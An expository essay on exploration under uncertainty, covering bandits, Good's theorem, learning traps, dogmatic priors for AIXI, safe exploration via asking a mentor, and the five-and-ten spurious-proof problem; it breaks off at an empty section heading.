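The policy is optimal only in the sense that it gives the highest expected discounted payoff as judged from the start, averaged over the candidate worlds by the agent's own prior. It may do badly in any one of those worlds. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (2014) separates this discounted setting from the regret setting of Lai and Robbins, where an agent has to keep testing inferior actions to do well in every world. A discounting agent does not have to keep testing them, because most of the weight in its total falls on early rounds. At g = 0.9, a loss that begins after round 100 hardly matters, since 0.9^100 is about 0.00003.

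Something similar can happen even when the agent's rewards during the trials don't matter. *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (2022) considers an experimenter who has a fixed number of trials and only needs to name the best action at the end. The Bayes-optimal method does best on average over the prior. But in some fixed worlds, as the number of trials grows, its expected loss shrinks far more slowly than that of a good method designed to work in every world. The paper attributes this to cases where the best action happens to look poor at first. The Bayes-optimal method then drops that action faster than other methods do and uses the remaining trials to compare actions whose results are closer.

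### Good's theorem and the price of a trial

These results may seem to conflict with I. J. Good's well-known 1967 theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change what the agent does. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives a short proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript from the 1920s.

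The proof compares two ways of taking a maximum. Suppose the agent is at p = 0.4 and has only one round to play. It can choose an action now, or first learn which world it is in without losing any payoff. The table shows each action's payoff in each world, multiplied by that world's probability.

| | Good world | Bad world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 5 |
| B | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 4 |

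An agent that chooses now must pick one row, and the better row is worth 5. An informed agent can pick the better entry in each column, which gives 4 + 3 = 7. Choosing column by column is never worse than choosing one row for all columns, and it is better unless one row is best in every column. If a weak test could only move p to 0.35 or 0.45, B's expected payoff would be at most 4.5. The agent would then choose A whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing.

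Good's theorem guarantees that free information never has negative value, but it doesn't limit how much payoff an agent may lose by gathering information, and under bandit feedback the agent has to take B to learn about B. For the earlier agent with p = 0.05 and g = 0.9, a free look at the world before the first round would be worth 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so the agent would give up as much as 2.5 for it. A trial of B gives the same information one round later, when it is worth 2.25, and lowers the expected payoff of the trial round from 5 to 0.5. The agent turns down the trial because the information is worth less than the 4.5 it would expect to lose in that round.

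The theorem also has exceptions when the information is free. Skyrms points out that the proof assumes an agent certain to update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. He imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst action. In the table above, this agent would get 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2 with the information and 5 without it. An agent that gives itself more than a 40% chance of behaving this way should refuse the information. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that real agents have good reasons to doubt how they will update, and that rationality can therefore require them to reject free and relevant information.

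Another exception comes from evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by their conditional expectations. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box first, and assumes that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Suppose they are right nine times out of ten. An evidential agent that doesn't look takes only the opaque box and expects $900,000. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because once it knows what is in the opaque box, taking both gives it $1,000 more. It therefore expects only $101,000 if it looks, and would pay a great deal to avoid looking.

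Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities. Some philosophers think that a rational agent with little evidence should have a range of probabilities instead, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't hold for such agents under plausible existing decision rules. In games, the theorem can fail because of the other players. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that the guarantee can fail where an agent's actions alter the probabilities of the states that matter to it. Gathering the evidence must also leave the payoffs unchanged. Striking a match, for example, shows whether it is dry but uses it up.

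The agent never tries B because it expects to lose more from the trial than it would gain from the result. None of these exceptions is involved, since the agent updates correctly, has exact probabilities and faces no predictor.

### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

The agent's errors about B have different fates depending on their direction. Suppose that g = 0.9 and one trial of B is conclusive.

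| Agent's probability for the good world | If B pays 10 | If B pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It tries B and stays with it | It tries B once, loses 5 and returns to A |
| 0.05 | It never tries B and forgoes 5 every round | It never tries B and loses nothing |

An agent that overestimates an action's payoff tries the action and sees evidence that the estimate is too high, but an agent that underestimates the payoff avoids the action and misses the evidence that would raise its estimate. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias toward low estimates arises even when a learner merely samples an action less after a bad result instead of avoiding it completely.

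For example, an action pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A learner tries it once, then makes nine more trials if it paid 1 but only one more if it paid 0. After a good start, the learner's expected average is (1 + 4.5)/10 = 0.55, because the nine later trials dilute the lucky first one. After a bad start, it is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The mean of the two is 0.40, which is below the action's value of 0.50 even though every payoff was drawn from the action's actual distribution.

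A Bayesian agent whose prior matches how often each world occurs doesn't have this bias overall. If twenty agents all estimate B's payoff at 0.5 and one of them is in the good world, their estimates are right on average. But the agent in the good world underestimates B by 9.5 and forgoes 5 in every round as a result, while the others overestimate it by 0.5 and lose nothing. A prior that is too pessimistic makes this worse, because the agent won't collect the data that would reveal the error.

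### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described a similar effect in learning, which they called the hot stove effect. They argue that learners repeat what has worked, and that this habit alone can turn them away from risky options. This offers another explanation for why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which observers tend to attribute to character or culture.

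We can calculate the strength of the effect in a simplified version of their mechanism. A safe action always pays 0. A risky action has payoffs that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the two actions are worth the same. Each learner starts with the risky action and switches to the safe one for good once the average of the risky payoffs they have received drops below 0. A classical result on random walks gives the share of learners still taking the risky action after n trials as C(2n, n)/4^n, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n.

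| Trials of the risky action | Share of learners still taking it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 6% |

The rule these learners follow contains no penalty for risk, but nearly all of them would seem to dislike risk to someone who watched them for a hundred rounds. They lose nothing by abandoning the risky action here, because the actions have equal value, but they do lose if the risky action is better. If its average payoff is 0.5 instead of 0, about 47% of the learners still abandon it at some point, usually after only a few trials.

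With full feedback, the learners would keep seeing the risky action's payoffs after they stopped choosing it. If it were the better action, its average would recover and they would return to it. Under bandit feedback, the unlucky learners stay away with an estimate below 0, while the lucky ones keep sampling until their estimates are accurate.

The learners in this model are cruder than the Gittins agent, which allows that a short run of bad payoffs may be misleading and so is slower to give up. But as the earlier example showed, it can be right to give up after a single zero. An observer who sees only that a learner avoided an action therefore can't tell whether the learner followed a naive rule or made the best use of limited time.

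### Learning traps in people

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term learning trap for a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience. They studied traps that arise because people don't attend to every feature of what they see. In their task, people repeatedly decide whether to approach or avoid an object. Avoiding earns nothing, and whether approaching earns a reward depends on a combination of two features.

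Suppose packages are blue or red and square or round. Opening a blue square one loses 1, and opening any other gains 1. A person who happens to open two or three blue square packages early on may conclude that blue ones are bad. From then on she opens only red packages, and gains 1 from each, as her rule predicts. She never opens a blue round package, so she never finds out that shape matters. If the four kinds are equally common, she gains an average of 0.5 per package she comes across, compared with 0.75 under the correct rule. She would also average 0.5 by opening everything, so her learning has not improved her results.

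Rich and Gureckis first used computer simulations to identify the properties a learner and an environment must have for this trap to appear, and then ran a series of experiments. When people saw payoffs only for the objects they approached (choice-dependent feedback), their choices mostly followed a rule based on one feature. When they saw the payoffs of every object, including those they avoided (full feedback), most took both features into account. In a version of the task with pictures of friendly and dangerous bees, fewer than 25% of the people with choice-dependent feedback learned the two-feature rule, despite ample opportunity. The full-feedback results show that the rule was not simply too hard for people to learn.

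Rich and Gureckis also tried several interventions that should have weakened the trap, but people still fell into it. In two other experiments, with 316 participants in total, the rule changed partway through. Learners who saw only the results of their own choices were unlikely to notice the change or learn the new rule, and telling them to expect a change did not help.

These people differ from the agent with p = 0.05, which knows that the good world is possible and has decided that a trial isn't worth the expected loss. Someone who has stopped looking at shape may not be considering the correct rule, in which case she can't weigh the value of testing it. Raising the stakes or lengthening the horizon would move the agent across its threshold for a trial, but may not change what she does. Even a trial that risked little might not help much if she opened a blue round package, gained 1 and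 put it down to luck.

### False beliefs about moves that nobody makes

Several agents can hold false beliefs about untried actions at once when the payoffs of those actions depend on how other people would respond. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define a situation in which each player's strategy is the best one given that player's beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about what happens in play but may be false about situations that never arise. If the players repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

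The more familiar Nash equilibrium requires players' beliefs about each other's strategies to be correct, even about responses to moves that nobody makes. The difference can change what people do. Suppose Ann and Ben run a business that pays each of them 1 per round. Either can call in an arbitrator, who gives 3 to one partner and nothing to the other. The arbitrator has a fixed favourite and doesn't know who called. Each partner is sure that the other is the favourite, so neither calls, the business carries on, and both receive the payoffs they expected.

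This cannot be a Nash equilibrium. If both partners knew whom the arbitrator favours, the favoured partner would call and get 3 instead of 1. If the arbitrator tossed a coin, each partner would get 1.5 on average, so both would want to call. The business survives only because at least one partner is wrong about how the arbitrator, who is never called, would decide.

Suppose now that the partners are uncertain, and Ann gives herself a 20% chance of being the favourite. If only one round's payoff were at risk, she would follow the single-agent rule and call whenever her odds exceed (1 − g) × 1/2, which is 1/20 at g = 0.9. Her odds are 1/4, so she would call. But Ben also sees the result. If the arbitrator favours him, he will call in every later round, and Ann will get nothing from then on. Calling therefore gives her either 3 in every round or 0 in every round, so it pays only if her chance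 of being the favourite is above one third. The discount factor doesn't affect this comparison, so at 20% Ann won't call, however patient she is.

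## When a trial cannot be undone

Until now, the agent could always go back to A after a bad result from B. Suppose instead that in the bad world, trying B once gives the agent 0 in that round and every later round, whatever it does next. This is a trap, an outcome that permanently lowers what the agent can obtain afterwards. Everything else stays the same, and p is still the agent's probability for the good world.

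Always taking A is still worth 5/(1 − g). Trying B is now worth 10/(1 − g) in the good world and nothing in the bad one, so its expected value is 10p/(1 − g). The agent should try B only if 10p > 5, which means p > 0.5.

| Discount factor | Probability needed if the agent can return to A | Probability needed if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

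In the reversible version, patience made a trial more attractive because the loss lasted only one round while the gain lasted forever. With the trap, both last forever, so g cancels out and the agent that plans ahead has the same threshold as the greedy agent. At p = 0.4 and g = 0.9, always taking A is worth 50, while trying B is worth 67 in the reversible version and 40 with the trap. The agent therefore stays with A however patient it is, and p stays at 0.4.

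### Heaven and hell swapped

No algorithm can avoid relying on a prior by doing well in both worlds, as Kosoy (2019) shows in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with a pair of worlds. In one world, action a gives a payoff of 1 in every round, but taking action b even once leaves the agent with 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions are swapped.

The agent must make its first choice before it has any evidence about which world it is in. Let q be the probability that it starts with b. In the first world, starting with b loses everything, so the expected regret over T rounds is at least qT. In the second world, starting with a loses everything, so the expected regret is at least (1 − q)T. These bounds sum to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Choosing by a fair coin toss minimizes the worst case, but the agent still expects to lose half of what it could have had.

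If the agent could recover from its mistake, it would learn from the first payoff which of the same two worlds it was in. It would then lose at most one round's payoff, however long it played.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and group researchers' approaches to it. Most researchers assume that the agent can recover from any error, for example because it is periodically reset. Some instead compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. By that measure, an agent in hell performs optimally, since no policy could do better there. Fewer give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, or let it ask for help.

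### Pressing every button, or only the safe ones

Without help or knowledge of that kind, the agent faces a dilemma. If it has many buttons, most harmless and one fatal, and tries each with probability 1/t in round t, it is certain to press the fatal one eventually, because the trials become rarer but never stop. *Musings on Exploration* concludes that endless exploration in a world with traps guarantees catastrophe. Its examples include an agent that overwrites its own source code with random bits.

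If the probability falls faster, as 1/t², an agent that survives the early rounds will probably never press the fatal button. But it will probably also never again press any particular harmless button, because the rule does not depend on what the agent believes about the buttons.

An agent that explores for the value of information avoids buttons it believes are fatal. Some of those buttons may be harmless or even very good to press, but the agent will never find out. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski prefers this kind of exploration, despite its weaker learning guarantees, because an agent with forced exploration would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

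*Musings on Exploration* goes further and predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove any forced exploration, because it expects to do better without it. A commenter disagrees, arguing that an agent would keep the forced steps if it recognised that they were useful. In the running example, the agent with p = 0.4 would remove them, because it expects a forced trial of B to reduce its total from 50 to 40 at g = 0.9. It would expect this even if the good world were real.

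Some formal settings can't express the dilemma. According to the essay, the usual decision theory for logical inductors scores each round separately, so an action that ruins all later rounds looks no worse than one that gives a low payoff in one round.

### A prior that makes every deviation look fatal

How much an agent misses by avoiding what it expects to be bad depends on its prior. AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, is an idealised agent that maximises expected discounted reward. Its prior is called universal because it gives some probability to every computable environment, and the average of these environments, weighted by the prior, is called a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that experience need not eventually correct AIXI's prior, even though that prior rules out no computable environment.

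Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Values are also scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any policy that a computer program can carry out, any universal mixture, and any number ε above 0, there is another universal mixture with the following property. As long as the policy's value under the original mixture stays above ε, the agent's only optimal choice under the new mixture is to keep following the policy.

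The proof adds one environment to the prior. This environment behaves like the original mixture while the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior gives it a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2 (the weights may sum to less than one). As long as the agent follows the policy, both give the same probabilities to what it observes, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε, just as the odds between the good and bad worlds stay fixed for an agent that only takes A. A deviation is worth 0 in the added environment and at most 1 in the original mixture, so the agent values it at no more than ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following the policy is worth more than ε, so the agent never deviates.

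With ε = 0.1, the agent values any deviation at 1/11 at most, or about 0.09, so it will follow a policy worth 0.11 indefinitely, even if a different action would pay 1 in every round from then on.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can keep AIXI pulling any bandit arm whose expected reward is above zero. In a task where the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. The agent abandons the policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it, because it then has little to lose. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at the prediction task, since hell in later rounds doesn't matter to it.

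For ε = 0.1, the dogmatic prior cuts the weight of each environment in the original prior by a factor of only 20. An agent that only predicts a sequence would recover from such a change after a limited number of extra errors, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. AIXI can't recover in this way, because it sees what follows a deviation from its policy only if it deviates. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, but its false belief about the actions it doesn't take persists.

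The result doesn't depend on AIXI's enormous range of hypotheses. Leike and Hutter say it applies to any Bayesian agent whose environments react to its actions, if the prior can be reweighted freely. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture. Ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from every state to every other, are an exception. If the agent considers only these and looks further and further ahead, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible one. Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior.

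### The price of being optimal in the long run

Extra exploration would free the agent from a dogmatic prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one remedy. A Thompson sampler draws a world at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. In the running example with p = 0.4, it takes B as soon as it draws the good world. If the bad world is real, A's payoffs never lower p, so the agent has a 60% chance of surviving each draw and about a 0.6% chance of surviving ten.

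*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that this weakness is not specific to Thompson sampling. The paper considers strongly asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in every computable environment, the value of the agent's policy approaches, with probability 1, the best value available from the agent's current position. This is a weaker requirement than low regret, since an agent in a trap meets it when nothing better is available there.

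Their theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches the maximum of 1, so the agent can't secure nearly perfect rewards forever. They call this No Heaven. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, and the event they have in mind is the agent's destruction.

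An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction has become inaccessible. The word fits an agent that acts in the real world, because a person or an autopilot that cannot find any way to destroy itself has lost most of its ordinary abilities.

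The proof shows that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must try every computable sequence of actions infinitely often in every recurring situation. Suppose it tries some sequence only ten times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Now consider a computable environment that matches the real one until the eleventh attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same record there, so it would behave the same way and never make the eleventh attempt. It would stay well short of the best available value, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal. If a sequence it must keep trying has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 0.004%.

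A second theorem covers weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the gap from the best available value vanish on average over time. Under this condition, either the agent is destroyed or its destruction stops being accessible in any fixed share of rounds. Leike and Hutter had complained that BayesExp, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later presented Inq, an agent that achieves it with a bounded horizon. Cohen and colleagues report that Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampler all try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

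The theorem's conclusion is so harsh because asymptotic optimality covers every computable environment, including those in which the next jump off a roof leads to paradise. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous every day.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that agents in dangerous worlds should not aim for asymptotic optimality, and they defend a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. In their example, one action always pays 0.5. With probability 1/2, the other never pays anything. Otherwise, it pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. With g = 0.9, a Bayesian agent does better by trying the second action at the start than by never trying it. But if it tries in round 100 and gets 0, it assigns probability 102/103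 to the action never paying. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.46, on a scale where the safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action does start paying later, the agent permanently forgoes half of the available reward.

### Assuming that there are no traps

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning it has no traps from which the agent can't escape. Cohen and colleagues think this is more dangerous than the usual simplifying assumption. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse with other kinds of noise, but one designed for a world without traps may fail completely in a world that has them.

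Demski looks for an assumption suited to an agent that explores only for the value of information, and describes a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the environment contains no traps and the agent starts out almost certain of this, with probability 1 − ε. The strong form assumes nothing about the agent's initial beliefs. The goal there is to prove that, given a discount factor close enough to 1 and adequate feedback about payoffs, the agent explores enough whenever it believes exploring is safe, so that only a belief in traps can keep it from learning. Demski offers both forms as results to aim for and has not proved either.

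We can see how certain the agent has to be by splitting the bad world in two. In the harmless version, B pays 0 and the agent can return to A. In the fatal version, which has probability f, one trial of B leaves it with 0 forever. Trying B is then worthwhile if

p > (1 − g + gf)/(2 − g),

and as g approaches 1, this becomes simply p > f. A very patient agent tries B if it considers the good world more likely than the fatal one. An agent that is 99% sure there are no traps could therefore still refuse, forever, to try an action with a 0.5% chance of being good. For the weak form to ensure enough exploration, ε has to be small compared with the probability of the prospects that the agent is meant to investigate.

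The original agent with p = 0.4 fits the strong form. Only its belief in the trap keeps it from trying B, since without that belief it would try B at any g above 1/3. A proof of the strong form would describe what such an agent explores, but would not guarantee it good payoffs if that belief is wrong.

Learning can be straightforward when there are no traps. A comment on Demski's essay describes a case where time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next. An agent with finitely many hypotheses can then treat each one as an arm of a bandit and learn by trial which gives the best results when acted on.

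### When a trap is only bad luck

Kosoy argues in a comment on *Musings on Exploration* that whether something counts as a trap depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. In her example, action A has a 70% chance of leading to heaven and a 30% chance of leading to hell, while action B has a 50% chance of each. If this is a single environment with random outcomes, A is the best action, and an agent that takes it has no regret even if it ends up in hell, because no policy would have had better odds.

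The same probabilities can also describe uncertainty about which of four deterministic worlds is real. If the outcomes of the two actions are independent, the worlds are as follows.

| Where the actions lead | Probability | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Both to heaven | 0.35 | Either |
| A to heaven, B to hell | 0.35 | A |
| A to hell, B to heaven | 0.15 | B |
| Both to hell | 0.15 | Either |

In the third world, A is a trap. The second and third worlds are the swapped pair from before, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret across all four worlds. A Bayesian agent still acts the same way under both descriptions, because its choice depends only on the averaged prior. It takes A and reaches heaven 70% of the time. The second description changes only the benchmark, which is now someone who knows in advance where each action leads and reaches heaven 85% of the time.

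Kosoy applies this to physics. Suppose quantum events look random but follow a deeper theory that would make them predictable. A strategy that is optimal for an agent that knows only quantum theory might look suicidal to an agent that knows the deeper theory. She concludes that nobody can realistically claim to build an agent that will almost certainly deal with every trap. She thinks a realistic aim is an agent that is optimal relative to our own beliefs, updated on the evidence.

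This is a good reason not to treat high regret over a class of worlds as proof that an agent has reasoned badly, but it doesn't solve the problem of dogmatic priors. AIXI with a dogmatic prior is also optimal relative to its own beliefs, and it can still follow a policy that earns little reward for its whole lifetime. Kosoy's standard avoids this problem only because it is defined in terms of our beliefs, so it assumes that we have a reasonable prior and can give it to the agent.

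*Musings on Exploration* and Kosoy both suggest letting the agent hand some of its decisions to a person as one way to do this without writing the knowledge down.

### Asking an advisor who knows the traps

Suppose an advisor knows which world is real, and the agent lets her make the first choice. She takes B in the good world and A in the bad one, and the agent repeats her choice from then on. With g = 0.9, this gives the agent 100 in the good world and 50 in the bad one. Always taking A gives it 50 in either world, so asking is worth 50p, which is 20 at p = 0.4 and 2.5 at p = 0.05. If p is above 0.5, the agent would have taken B anyway, and asking is worth 50(1 − p) because it avoids the trap. By Good's theorem, free advice of this kind can't lower the agent's expected payoff. If the advisor charges, the agent should pay any price below these amounts.

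The agent learns about B here without taking a risk because the advisor's choice is evidence about the world. When a well-informed advisor chooses A, B becomes more suspect. The proof that the odds stay fixed excluded this case.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning turns this into a general method. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor acts in its place, and the agent sees her action and the state that follows. Kosoy requires that in every state, the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and has a probability above some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

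The advisor therefore has to know where the traps are, but not which action is best. In a bandit without traps, even someone who picks actions at random would qualify as an advisor, and an agent that always delegated to her would do badly. The agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe, then work out for itself which safe action has the highest payoff.

Suppose, for example, that the advisor takes B only one time in ten in the good world and never in the bad one. The agent delegates whenever it would like to try B. If it ever sees her take B, it knows that B is safe. Each time she takes A instead, the odds of the good world fall by a tenth. If p starts at 0.4, 40 such delegations bring the odds below 1 to 99, and the agent can then drop the good world. If the good world is real, the agent wrongly drops it about 1.5% of the time.

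A patient agent loses less from slow advice. With this advisor and g = 0.9, an agent in the good world that keeps delegating until it sees B can expect a total of about 76, a gain of 26 out of the 50 that immediate advice would add. At g = 0.99, it gets 92% of the gain from immediate advice.

Kosoy's algorithm does much the same with many hypotheses. At intervals it draws one at random, as a Thompson sampler does, and follows the policy that is optimal under it. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis rules out the advisor taking that action in the current situation. If one does, it delegates to the advisor. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, which keeps the number of delegations down but creates a small chance of discarding the true hypothesis.

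Her theorem assumes finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and a known reward for each state. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, one of them must be true, and the advisor must meet the two requirements under all of them. The discount factor, g, must also be close enough to 1. The bound on average regret per round then shrinks in proportion to (1 − g)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as 1/(1 − g)^(1/4). Raising g from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the agent's horizon 10,000 times as long, but it cuts the regret bound to a tenth and requires only about ten times as many delegations. The regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, somewhat faster than N^1.5, so it guarantees little for an agent with very many hypotheses.

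Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments and is more likely to defer to a mentor when it expects to learn more by watching her. They assume that the agent's horizon is bounded and that the mentor's actual policy is among those Mentee considers. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

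Cohen and colleagues also tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps, each of which lowers the agent's reward by 30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to her in about 7% of steps and did better than she did. It also outperformed Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampler, which explored until they fell into traps. But they warn that Mentee may still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs, if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

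A mentor may protect the agent without being able to explain the danger. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar. Someone who only vetoed the agent's proposals might not recognise the danger of such a sequence, but she would be unlikely to carry it out herself.

The agent also has to know when to ask a mentor for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees a new situation in every round and never observes its payoffs. They assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Even with this assumption and a mentor who never makes a mistake, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some cases. They prove that such an agent can avoid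 catastrophe if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The later work by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much as the mentor, with infinitely many possible states and no resets.

That guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it doesn't promise that the agent will do better than she does. Kosoy's agent can outdo its advisor, but only if the advisor sometimes takes the best action. If she doesn't know whether B is a trap, and so takes A in both worlds, the agent's odds will still be 2 to 3 after watching her for a million rounds.

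## When the agent can predict its own choice

An agent that never takes B may keep a false estimate of B's payoff forever. If the agent can also predict its own choice, it may validly derive such an estimate from the fact that it won't take B.

The agents in the earlier sections could not make this mistake, because each world in their priors listed a payoff for every action, whether or not they took it. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about may instead have only a description of that world, which includes its own program, and have to infer the payoff of each action from it.

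The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that knows its own program can end up with the $5.

### True statements about a bill that nobody takes

Their agent spends a fixed amount of time searching for proofs of statements of the form

"if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y",

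where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The world is another short program, which pays the agent the value of the bill it takes.

A valid proof can favour the 5, because in the logic the agent uses, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the agent takes the 5, then "if I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get 0" are both true, because the agent doesn't take the 10. The second statement does no harm to an agent that has already chosen, but this agent can prove it before choosing and act on it.

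### How Löb's theorem closes the loop

Löb's theorem (1955) is about formal systems that can express claims about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Even a reliable system can therefore prove the first statement only for those P that it can prove anyway.

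Now let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
3. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
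5. This reasoning uses only the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out and prove the statement in step 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Up to step 5, the argument only assumes that a proof exists. Löb's theorem then shows that one does. The agent's reasoning is valid and everything it proves is true, but it mistakenly treats "if I take the 10, I get 0" as information about what the 10 is worth. Demski and Garrabrant call such a conditional a spurious counterfactual.

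Thinking for longer doesn't help. The agent takes the 10 by default when it has too little time to find a proof, but always takes the 5 when it has enough. The problem doesn't require unlimited computing power either. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. This kind of reasoning can also be useful, since Critch uses the result to show that programs which can write proofs about each other can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

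### Whether the example is rigged

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to a version in which the agent searches only for a proof of P. Such an agent isn't looking for the best action, because its programmer has told it to act on one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their own example, where finding a proof can only make the agent take the 5.

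A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two bills lead to and take the better bill. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the world program gives a short proof that each bill pays its face value. But a spurious proof may be shorter if the world runs a long calculation before paying out the 10, as in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance.) A proof that the 10 pays its face value has to work through the calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it because it relies on the agent not taking the 10.

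Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when a simple agent goes wrong. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, choosing the 10 if there is a tie. To find out whether a given statement has a proof, the agent uses a halting oracle, which is an imaginary device.

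Suppose the first payoff the agent checks is 0 for taking the 10 and 5 for taking the 5. If it could prove that it won't take the 10, it would record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and so take the 5. A proof that it won't take the 10 would therefore make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

Now suppose the agent checks a payoff of 10 first for both bills. If it could prove that it won't take the 10, it would still record a payoff of 10 for that bill, and would then take the bill because no payoff is higher. The proof's conclusion would be false, which can't happen in a sound system (one that proves only true statements). The agent therefore has no such proof, so it records the correct payoffs and takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen proves that checking the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever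 the true payoffs are.

As with the learners who avoid options they underestimate, only underestimates persist. If the agent assigns a spuriously low payoff to the 10, it doesn't take the 10, and not taking it keeps the statement true.

### Playing chicken with the universe

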